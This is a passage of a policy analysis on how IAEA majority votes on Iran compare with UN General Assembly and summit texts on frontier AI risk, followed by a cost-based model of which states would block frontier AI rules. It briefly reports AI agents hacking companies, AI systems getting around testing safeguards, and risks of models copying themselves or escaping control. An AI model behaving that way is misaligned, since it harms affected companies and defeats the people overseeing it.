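Iran, Russia and China argue that these votes turn an inspection agency into a tool of whichever governments can assemble a majority. In a joint statement in September, they said that referral "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against 'flawed' IAEA resolution* reported that, after the June vote, Iran's mission in Vienna called the resolution "devoid of the professionalism expected from a technical body". Iran's foreign ministry added in September that roughly a third of the board had opposed the text or withheld support, which is correct, since 12 of the 35 members did not vote for it.

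Part of the complaint is hard to dismiss. The United States sponsored the resolutions, bombed some of the sites that inspectors want to visit, and has been at war with Iran for much of 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quotes Iran's concern that the United States, as a board member, would learn what inspectors found and could use it for further attacks. Iran would have reason to worry about this even if every board vote had been fair. A consensus rule would not solve the problem, because the United States would still have a seat and receive the agency's reports.

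Iran's other main argument is weaker. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Iran had not been in breach and that the alleged violations resulted from the attacks (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). The attacks may explain why inspectors cannot safely enter a ruined plant. But Al-Monitor (2026) notes that the finding of non-compliance predates the war and concerns uranium traces at undeclared sites. The board made that finding a day before the first strikes, based on years of work by inspectors.

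Supporters of the votes reply that refusing to act is also a political choice. The Australian Embassy in Vienna argued in June 2025 that the board would undermine its own role if it did nothing about serious and prolonged non-compliance. In its EEAS statement on the referral, the EU said that the statute required this step and that the board's credibility depended on it. The sponsors likewise told the board that its members were as obliged to report a breach as Iran was to comply with safeguards.

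By the sponsors' own account, the board put off the report at five meetings over 15 months to give Iran time to change course. That delay is hard to justify if reporting was compulsory. If the board could choose when to report, its choice was at least partly political. But the delay also weakens the charge that a hostile majority was rushing to punish Iran, since the sponsors could have tried to refer it in June 2025.

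Some states also joined the majority over time. The board's membership changes after the general conference in late September, so the same 35 states took part in the votes of November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026. Support rose from 19 to 21 to 23, while abstentions fell from 12 to 10 to 8, even though the last resolution was the toughest. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors may have persuaded some governments, but American and European lobbying could have produced the same change.

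### Do votes drive holdouts away?

The more practical worry is that a government that loses a vote will stop cooperating. The best evidence is from February 2006, when the board voted to report Iran and, in the same month, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so inspectors lost access they had been using. Iran also ended the Cairo agreement after losing a vote in November 2025 and shut out inspectors after losing another in June 2026.

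The other cases are weaker evidence than they seem that votes lead states to reduce access. North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the board found it in breach, so the demand to see the two sites was probably enough to drive it out. Iran's law of July 2025 followed 12 days of bombing as well as a vote, and Iran blames the bombing. Boards also tend to vote on states that are already refusing to cooperate, and some of these would have reduced access further even without a vote.

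The chemical weapons treaty is evidence against the worry that outvoted states will leave. Its members outvoted Russia, China, Iran and Syria on major questions, and none of the four left. A state that left would have lost its say in later decisions and signaled an interest in chemical weapons. Leaving also would not have stopped the investigators who were already working without Syria's help.

The OPCW could name an attacker from evidence gathered outside the attacker's control, so it lost little by outvoting Syria. The IAEA can learn where Iran's uranium is only if Iran lets it look, so a vote risks the access it is meant to secure. Requiring consensus would have avoided that risk only by letting Iran's partners block a finding, and Iran had already left the agency's questions unanswered for six years, so the board was probably right to make the finding. The board had less to gain from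 repeating its demands in November 2025, when inspectors were returning to undamaged sites and the earlier finding was still in force.

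## Checking the record: frontier AI risk in UN General Assembly texts

No government has yet asked a universal body to adopt a binding rule on frontier AI, so there is no outvoted holdout or blocked amendment to study. The record consists of a series of General Assembly resolutions, starting in March 2024, and several declarations that smaller groups of governments had recently made. The declarations mention catastrophic harm from the most capable models, but the resolutions do not. The public drafts contain no sign that anyone proposed such language and had it rejected, so although the difference looks like dilution, the drafts don't establish that it is.

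### What the smaller groups had agreed

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union recognized the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They mentioned cybersecurity, biotechnology and the difficulty of controlling systems that do not follow human intent. The signatories included China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, so the group extended beyond rich Western states.

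Two days earlier, the G7 had published the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary list of eleven actions for organizations that develop advanced AI. The code lists dangers they should look for, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement that counted a model's ability to evade human oversight among the severe risks. The ministers also planned more work on thresholds before the next summit. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

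These club texts are specific about danger but weak on nearly everything else. All of them are voluntary, each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody can penalize a company or a state that ignores them. A universal version would therefore have no legal force or penalties to lose, but it could lose the named dangers, the tests for them and the promise to hold back a model.

### What the Assembly adopted

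| Text | Who led it | Adoption | Domain | Closest wording on severe risk, control or testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States | No vote | Civilian | "Accidents and compound threats from malicious actors"; testing before deployment |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China | No vote | Civilian | "Potential risks and challenges" |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | All members | No vote | Civilian | A scientific panel to assess risks, among other things |
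| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | Netherlands and South Korea | 159 to 2, 5 abstentions | Military | Arms race, miscalculation, escalation, spread to non-state actors |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain | No vote | Civilian | "Opportunities, risks and impacts"; "robust human oversight" |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Mexico | 118 to 9, 44 abstentions | Nuclear command | AI "could reduce human control and oversight" |
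| Second resolution on military AI, autumn 2025 | Follows 79/239 | 166 to 5, 5 abstentions, in committee | Military | Same subject as 79/239 |

None of these texts sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities, calls for others to set one, or provides for holding back a model that crosses one.

The American resolution is the best test of the objection because its sponsor had signed the Bletchley Declaration four months earlier. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) has a long paragraph on risk, most of which concerns obstacles to development, wider digital divides, discrimination, false information and violations of human rights. The last item is an increased risk of accidents and of threats from malicious actors. This could include a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen, but the resolution does not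 give that example.

The resolution's operative part follows the Hiroshima code closely enough to suggest that the drafters worked from it. Both documents cover testing before release, reports of vulnerabilities and misuse afterwards, physical security, information-sharing, and watermarks or other labels for AI-generated content. But the resolution leaves out the code's list of dangers to look for, so a government could follow it by encouraging tests for bias alone. A developer following the code would also have to consider weapons and models that copy themselves.

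The verbs are weaker too. The clause on testing falls under a paragraph in which the Assembly "encourages" states to act "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities. In the only passage that resembles a stop rule, the Assembly calls on states to refrain from using, or stop using, AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. This is firmer than the resolution's language on accidents or malicious use, but it concerns the use of systems, not their development.

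When the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, introduced the text, she told the Assembly that AI posed "existential, universal challenges". SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* quotes the speech, in which her first example was deepfakes that could distort political debate. The resolution does not use the word "existential", but she does not seem to have meant human extinction by it. SC Magazine also describes the adoption as unanimous, but the General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to its own record.

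China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), followed in July and is mostly about helping developing countries build and use AI. Its sentence on misuse begins with nearly the same words as the American one but ends with "could pose potential risks and challenges" instead of the American list. China's ambassador called the American text "more general" and said his own was about capacity-building, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He also thanked the United States for its help. More than 140 states sponsored the Chinese text, and UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports that more than 120 backed the American one, so many governments must have backed both.

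The Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted that September alongside the broader Pact for the Future, created two institutions instead of rules: a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance that is open to governments, companies and campaigners. *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, from CADE, a civil society project that follows digital policy, shows that both ideas were there at the start of the negotiations. The opening of that draft, which Teleanu reproduces in *Global Digital Compact*, committed states to "anticipate and mitigate risks", again without specifying any.

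### Was risk language taken out?

The public drafting record of the American resolution is short. Fifty-five sponsors submitted the text on 11 March 2024, and the Assembly adopted it ten days later. The number of sponsors more than doubled in that time, but the new sponsors did not change the text. If another government asked the United States to drop a reference to catastrophic harm, it did so privately before 11 March, and nobody has published evidence of such a request.

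The record is much fuller for Resolution 79/325, which set up the panel and the dialogue. Costa Rica and Spain ran the negotiations and published one discussion paper and five drafts between February and July 2025.

| Feature | In the early versions | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning and "early warnings" by the panel | In the paper of 28 February | Gone by 19 March |
| Assessment of AI's capabilities | In the February paper and March draft | Gone by 15 May |
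| Research by the panel itself | In the February paper, on gaps in countries' capacity | From May, the panel only reviews existing research |
| Status of the panel's report | "Policy-relevant" in May | Also "non-prescriptive" from 4 June |
| A standing Assembly body on AI | Proposed in May | Gone by 4 June |
| A common text on AI governance | In May, a declaration for the Assembly to adopt | In August, consultations on "common understandings" |
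| Disclosure of panel members' interests | Compulsory in March | Only encouraged on 4 June; compulsory again from 24 June |

For frontier AI, the most important loss is early warning. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) would have had the panel look ahead and warn governments about "rapidly evolving AI technologies". The first full draft appeared in March, less than three weeks later, without this task, and states did not hold their first reading of it until 1 April, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Either Costa Rica and Spain dropped the task on their own judgment, or someone objected in private. The two countries had cautioned that the Elements Paper did not necessarily contain proposed wording, and the March draft did promise "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field".

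The final text drops that phrase too. It calls for one annual report from the panel and lets the panel issue thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". The panel could still use a brief to warn of an urgent danger, but the text no longer instructs it to.

Some of the pressure to narrow the panel's work came from business. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked for a clear statement that the panel would not do new research but would distil the findings of others, including national AI safety institutes. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the draft of 15 May contained something close to this. But the same draft dropped the word "capabilities", which ICC had proposed keeping, so ICC's comments are a poor explanation for that deletion. Governments may also have wanted the limit on new research for their own reasons.

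The draft of 4 June was the weakest. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists changes including the loss of the standing Assembly body and a cut in the panel's reports to the Assembly from two a year to one. Two weeks later, Global Partners Digital complained in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the new institutions might not deliver a transparent, effective approach based on human rights. The draft of 24 June was a little stronger. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records that it again allowed up to two reports a year, made disclosure of interests compulsory and barred UN employees from the panel. The consensus negotiations therefore did not move the text in a single direction, even over five months.

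The planned statement on AI governance went through more versions than any other part of the text. In May it was a declaration that the Assembly would adopt. On 4 June the UN draft reduced it to a chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact, and on 24 June it became a separate resolution. The UN draft of 17 July called for states to hold "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration". The text adopted in August, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for consultations to agree on "common understandings" instead. Diplomats can agree on common understandings without producing a signed text, so the change makes it easier for the process to end in 2027 with very little agreed.

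The discussion paper, the operative part of the March draft, the June and July drafts quoted here and the final text all contain the word "risks", but none mentions catastrophic harm, loss of control or capability thresholds. This absence is the most important finding for the objection. Consensus may have removed some of the panel's functions, but it did not remove frontier-risk language, because the starting text had none.

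### The military exclusion

The exclusion of military AI is a separate loss of scope, and the sponsors of both 2024 resolutions introduced it themselves. The American text defines the systems it covers as those "in the non-military domain", and the Chinese text excludes military purposes in similar words. The exclusion widened during the negotiations on the panel. On 4 June it appeared in the preamble as a description of the Compact. On 24 June the UN draft applied it to the resolution, and by 17 July it also covered the activities of the panel and the dialogue.

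The Bletchley Declaration has no such exclusion. Like the companies' thresholds in Seoul, it concerns what a model can do, whoever uses it. The same general-purpose model can serve a hospital and an air force, and it could escape its developer's control or have its weights stolen before it has any customers. These dangers do not clearly fit the Assembly's division by use. The panel can probably study them as civilian research, but a member who disliked the topic could argue that work with military funding or customers is outside the panel's mandate.

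Governments had discussed military AI in smaller groups before the Assembly took up the subject in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The main group met at the REAIM conferences in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain* traces Resolution 79/239 to those conferences, so in this case a club did take its subject to the universal body.

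The resulting resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), is more direct about danger than its civilian counterparts. It lists the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation and proliferation to non-state actors. However, it calls on states only to keep assessing the implications, exchange views and send their opinions to the Secretary-General. It also excludes civilian AI, which completes the split between civilian and military texts.

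One item seems to have been lost. In September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States and Britain, endorsed a blueprint at the Seoul conference that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Resolution 79/239, adopted that December, has safeguards for "human judgment and control over the use of force" but nothing on nuclear weapons. This is the closest example in the AI record of dilution in the strict sense, but it is unclear whether the sponsors tried to include the clause and failed, or left it out to introduce the subject without controversy.

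The resolution passed in committee by 165 votes to two, with North Korea and Russia against and six abstentions, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Under a consensus rule, either opponent could have blocked it.

A year later, the UN General Assembly addressed nuclear command again in a separate text. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* expresses concern that AI-driven decisions in nuclear command systems could weaken human control. It is the Assembly's clearest statement about losing control of an AI system. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico introduced it, and none of them has nuclear weapons.

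No state with nuclear weapons supported it. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The committee vote had been almost the same, at 115 to eight with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* also lists Argentina and Burundi among the opponents in committee.

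A majority vote therefore kept the strong wording but lost the support of every state whose behavior it concerned. Under consensus, the sponsors would have had to soften the text or give it up. It is hard to say which outcome does more for safety. A recommendation that nine governments reject does not directly change their command systems, but the vote records their refusal, which a consensus text would have hidden.

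The companion resolution on military AI in general kept nearly all its support, with 166 votes in committee. But the United States, which had co-sponsored the 2024 version, opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The main change from the year before was in American policy, as the subject, the body and the voting rule were the same.

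### The votes of 2026

The Assembly had created the scientific panel without a vote, but it had to vote on the members. On 12 February 2026 the United States objected to the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts. According to a UN press release, the appointments passed by 117 votes to two. Paraguay and the United States voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Uruguay, speaking for the main group of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

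If the Assembly had needed consensus, it could not have appointed the panel's members. The vote did not win the cooperation of the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, but the panel can review published research without American help. In this respect, the panel is more like the investigators who named Syria as an attacker than inspectors who need to enter a plant.

Under Resolution 79/325, the panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue. IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance* describes the Dialogue's launch meeting in New York in September 2025, and the Assembly scheduled the first full session for Geneva in 2026. Neither the report nor the session can create a duty for a developer, because the report must be non-prescriptive and the session is only required to produce a summary written by its two chairs. Even a blunt warning about loss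 of control would represent the opinion of 40 people serving in a personal capacity. In a comparison of standards, the report should count as evidence for a rule, not as a rule that governments have accepted.

The panel's future is also not guaranteed. Its members' terms end on 11 February 2029, and the Assembly may reconsider its mandate during the 2027 review. If states cannot agree on changes in that review, the mandate stands. New members will still have to be appointed, however, and the United States can call another vote.

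A new resolution introduced by Russia reached the Assembly's economic committee in late November 2026. Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. Коммерсантъ reports 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, reports 47. The full Assembly is due to consider the resolution in December.

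The committee split over issues other than frontier risk. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) describes the draft as supporting the work of the panel and the dialogue. The draft leaves out military uses, and its language on respecting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems matches a sentence in the American resolution of 2024. The United States complained that the draft favored particular technologies. Ireland, for the EU, complained that it tried to steer the 2027 review before the real discussions had begun, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poor countries had no secure funding to attend the next dialogue.

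The draft needed only 69 of the 136 votes cast for and against, so its sponsors had ten to spare. Under majority rule, no single state could have vetoed stronger demands on safety, and the draft could still have passed with them if its supporters had agreed. But nothing suggests that the sponsors wanted to ask for more.

A divided vote on AI in 2026 is weak evidence of anything special about AI, because consensus was breaking down on many subjects. The committee put 12 of its 13 texts to a vote that day, including one on sand and dust storms that passed by 179 to three. A year earlier, 49 of 63 drafts in the disarmament committee had gone to a vote, by the UN's count.

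### The summits as a check

Frontier risk dropped out of the AI summit declarations even though the summits have no UN rules. This suggests that universal membership and UN procedure were not what kept it out of General Assembly texts. The February 2025 Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI dealt mainly with access, innovation, work and energy use. It recalled the earlier summits' commitments but did not repeat the language on catastrophic harm or settle the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had planned to pursue. The February 2026 New Delhi declaration was also mostly about development, access and trustworthy use.

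The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. US Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, said the statement did not go far enough on national security or offer enough practical clarity about global governance. The weaker text thus lost the support of a state that wanted more, as a partial reform of the diamond rules had in 2025.

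This check is imperfect because the summits were growing too. Bletchley's declaration had the support of 28 countries, and Paris's had about twice as many. A host that wants many signatures has a reason to avoid contentious passages, even though no guest has a veto. Still, a state that dislikes a summit declaration can decline to sign it, so reluctant states had less power there than in a consensus body, and the frontier-risk language shrank anyway. The choice of theme probably mattered more. France and India planned summits about AI's economic and social uses and said so in advance.

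### Six points and three explanations

| Point | Smaller groups, to May 2024 | Assembly's civilian texts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Voluntary | Recommendations | None |
| Precision | Named dangers; thresholds for companies to set | General risks; tests for unspecified risks | Clear loss |
| Scope | The most capable models; fewer than 30 countries | All civilian AI; 193 states | Wider, but without military uses |
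| Monitoring | Companies publish their own policies | A panel reviews research, not conduct | Different in kind |
| Consequences of breach | None | None | None |
| Updating | Whatever the next summit agrees | Yearly reports; new resolutions by vote if necessary | Some gain |

The General Assembly's March 2024 resolution is less precise about AI risk than the club statements, and a change in US policy cannot explain the difference. Under the same administration, the United States endorsed the catastrophic-harm language at Bletchley in November 2023, led the Assembly resolution, which omitted it, and endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks in May 2024.

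Much of the difference comes from the texts' different purposes. Both 2024 resolutions came under an agenda item on following up the UN's economic and social conferences, and the title of the US-led one ends with "for sustainable development". A text on closing digital divides is unlikely to set a threshold for biological weapons risk.

But the sponsor also chose the resolution's purpose, and wider membership may have affected that choice in a way no draft would show. A sponsor that wants the support of 120 governments will pick a subject they care about. If American officials had considered a resolution on catastrophic risk but dropped it because it would not attract developing countries, the membership would have weakened the text before anyone wrote it. That is plausible, but India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria signing the Bletchley Declaration is evidence against it, because they accepted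 the strong language there, at a summit on that subject.

From 2025 on, policy in leading states is a better explanation than new members or a new voting rule. The United States went from sponsoring a resolution on military AI to opposing its successor, declined to sign the statement in Paris, and tried to stop appointments to a panel whose creation it had not blocked six months earlier.

The 2027 consultations on "common understandings" offer an easy way to test how much membership matters. A government could propose the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm word for word. If others struck it out, that would be the first documented case of a universal body removing frontier-risk language, and we would know who objected.

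## Who would pay for frontier AI rules, and who would block them

Without a voting record on binding frontier AI rules, a government can still estimate where resistance would come from by working out how much a rule would burden each state. A state that would bear little of the burden has little reason to demand a weaker rule. Most frontier AI rules would burden a few states heavily and the rest very little, so any dilution would probably start with states the rule cannot work without.

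### Where the developers, computers and chips are

In *Geopolitics of AI*, updated in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself. Ownership is also concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

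The training of leading models is even more concentrated. Poleg charted Epoch's database of notable models by country and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train them.

The Chinese figures are the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat theirs as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power.

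One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). South Korean firms make most of the memory used with these chips. A Dutch firm, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. China has its own supplier in Huawei, but Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

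For predicting vetoes, it helps to sort states by what they do with AI, although some do more than one thing.

The United States and China both have frontier AI developers, but China has about a seventh of the American computing power. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Depending on the rule, China would have the interests of a leader or of a challenger trying to catch up.

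France, India, South Korea and the Gulf states are among those trying to build strong models or the data centers to run them. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American think tank CNAS, tracks such government projects. Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of them and models 32 percent, and governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Many of these governments may end up running other people's models in their own data centers, which would not make their countries frontier developers.

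Most of the UN's 193 members mainly use AI models built elsewhere. They pay for access to American models or run open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download and adapt.

The main chip suppliers are Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Taiwan is not a UN member, so it would probably have no vote on a universal standard, even though any rule enforced through chip supply would depend on Taiwan.

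### What three rules would cost

The cost to each state depends heavily on what the rule requires.

| Kind of state | Testing before release | A threshold above which developers hold models back | A pause in frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has frontier developers | Some delay, and disclosure to outsiders | Income from the best models, and their scientific and military uses | Part of its lead, and part of the return on new data centers |
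| Trying to build them | The same tests, paid for out of smaller revenues | Little at first, then as much as the leaders | A chance to catch up, or a lasting gap, depending on whom the pause covers |
| Mainly uses models | Later access | No access to the strongest models | Slower improvement, though existing models still work |
| Supplies chips | Almost nothing | Some future demand | Many export orders |

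A universal testing duty would add least to what developers already do. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. American developers also face duties at home under frontier safety laws passed by three states. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot". The leaders' main loss from a universal testing duty would therefore be secrecy, if foreign inspectors could learn how a model works.

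The expense would be a greater burden for challengers. If the six Chinese firms together spent as much on testing as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, they would spend about ten times as large a share of their revenue as those two companies do.

A capability threshold would also affect states without developers. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights. Regulators would therefore have reason to stop open release at a lower level of danger than they would stop paid access. Countries that rely on free models would lose out, and so would China, whose companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish many of their models.

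A pause would cost the most. Companies are spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. But frontier labs don't use most of this computing power, so a pause limited to frontier training would leave much of it in use. Chip suppliers would still lose orders. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* links the AI boom to year-on-year export growth of 62 percent in Taiwan and 105 percent in South Korea in the first two months of 2026.

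Challengers would gain from a pause that stopped only models above the current frontier, because they could keep training until they reached it. A pause on all large training runs would keep them behind the leaders. A challenger might therefore support the first and veto the second.

### Why diamonds and illicit finance were different

The diamond and money-laundering rules required many of the reluctant states to change their own conduct. Diamond producers had to control their mines and exports, and FATF expects countries to rewrite banking laws and pay for supervisors even where there is very little money to launder. In both cases, wider membership brought in governments that would bear heavy costs.

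A rule on frontier developers would require very little of most new members, because they have no such developers. Kenya or Uruguay could accept strict testing of American and Chinese models and would only have to wait slightly longer for new versions. The most reluctant states would probably be the ones that any serious founding group has to include, contrary to the assumption behind the common objection that founders are willing and newcomers reluctant.

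This holds only while frontier work stays where it is. If a developer could escape the rule by moving its training abroad, every country with enough computing power would need inspectors and enforcement, much as every financial center needs bank supervisors. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* finds that a few very large data centers planned outside the United States, China and Europe would together use almost 24 gigawatts, more than all of Europe's projected AI capacity in 2031. Some of those sites may never open, but their host governments would have much more at stake than a country that only uses AI.

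### A worked example

A simple formula shows when a rule's cost would lead a state to veto it. Suppose a rule of strictness *s* gives a state a benefit of *b* × *s*, so each step of strictness is worth the same. The rule costs the state *c* × *s*², so doubling the strictness quadruples the cost. The state gains as long as *bs* is greater than *cs*², which means *s* must be below *b*/*c*. It gains most when *s* is half of *b*/*c*.

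The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate any real country's interests.

| State | Benefit, *b* | Cost, *c* | Favorite rule | Strictest rule it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Challenger | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| User | 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 10 |

If every member must consent, a group made up only of developers can agree on a rule with a strictness of up to 2. Adding one user state, or a hundred, doesn't change that limit, because each would accept a much stricter rule. The limit falls to 1.5 if one challenger joins.

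The user state's limit on strictness is high because its costs are low, even though it gains the least from each increase in strictness. A government that cares little about frontier risk may therefore have no reason to block a strict rule.

Leaving the challenger out might not help, because the developer's benefit of 4 depends on the challenger, its main rival, following the same rule. If the challenger stays outside and its models cause some of the harm the rule was meant to prevent, that benefit might fall to 2. The developer would then accept nothing above 1, which is less than the 1.5 it could have agreed on with the challenger inside.

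### The two leading states

The formula predicts that a developer state will accept a mild rule and resist a strict one. The United States has gone further than this by rejecting global governance of AI altogether. In February 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). By September American officials planned to press other G20 countries not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). That month President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

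The administration may think a rule would bring little benefit. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump has called the existential threat from AI a "hoax". The developer in the example would accept nothing above 0.25 if its benefit were 0.5 instead of 4.

Alternatively, the administration may object to international bodies regardless of what they require. A state would then incur a fixed loss as soon as it accepted an outside authority. The developer in the example gains at most 2, from its favorite rule, so a fixed loss above 2 would make it refuse every rule, however mild.

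The fixed cost probably explains more. In the same week as Trump's speech, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A government that saw no danger would have had little use for either. Both arrangements let the United States cooperate without giving other states a say.

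Commercial advantage matters too. After the G7 summit in June, Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* described the United States as opposing multilateral agreements that could undermine its industrial lead.

The American companies that would bear much of the cost have taken a different position from their government. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly and give independent evaluators complete access. Roytburg reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia thought the fears were overblown. Developers lose less from a slowdown if their competitors also slow down, whereas a chip seller loses orders either way. The companies' support would make a rule easier to carry out, but they have no vote in an intergovernmental body.

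It is also unclear how strict a rule they would accept. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI safety, which promises mechanisms for shutting models down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the call lacks enforcement power.

China supports global governance in principle. Its July 2025 action plan called for systems to test AI, graded management of its risks, shared infrastructure and respect for national sovereignty. It also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). President Xi Jinping called the organization an answer to the call of the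 Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its stated aim is beneficial, safe and fair AI, but that aim does not commit developers to any test or threshold.

China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But when more than 20 mostly European leaders called for binding safety measures in September, neither China nor the United States supported the call. The formula predicts this behavior for a challenger. China may welcome a body that restrains the leader or gives China more influence, and still refuse a strict rule for its own companies. Its support for UN governance therefore does not imply support for a capability threshold.

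### The EU and the chip suppliers

The call for binding measures came from Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The leaders cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A day later, 21 countries and the European Commission had signed, and the signatories wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

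These governments have relatively little to lose. Europe has one well-known challenger, Mistral, and the *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe will own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2031. EU members already have the AI Act, so a universal testing duty would mostly require other companies to do what those selling in Europe already must. Their concern may still be sincere, but their support is little evidence of what the states with the most developers would accept.

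The Dutch signature is more informative because ASML's sales depend on demand for advanced chips. But the call is for testing and oversight, which would barely affect those sales, so the signature does not show whether the Netherlands would accept a pause.

Japan has leaned toward the American approach. Its foreign ministry has published the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, whose signatories want to promote entrepreneurship and innovation and describe chip manufacturing as part of AI's "physical backbone". As a supplier with that outlook, Japan would probably resist any rule that cut demand for chips. But the statement does not rule out safety duties, and Japan led the G7's work on the voluntary Hiroshima code.

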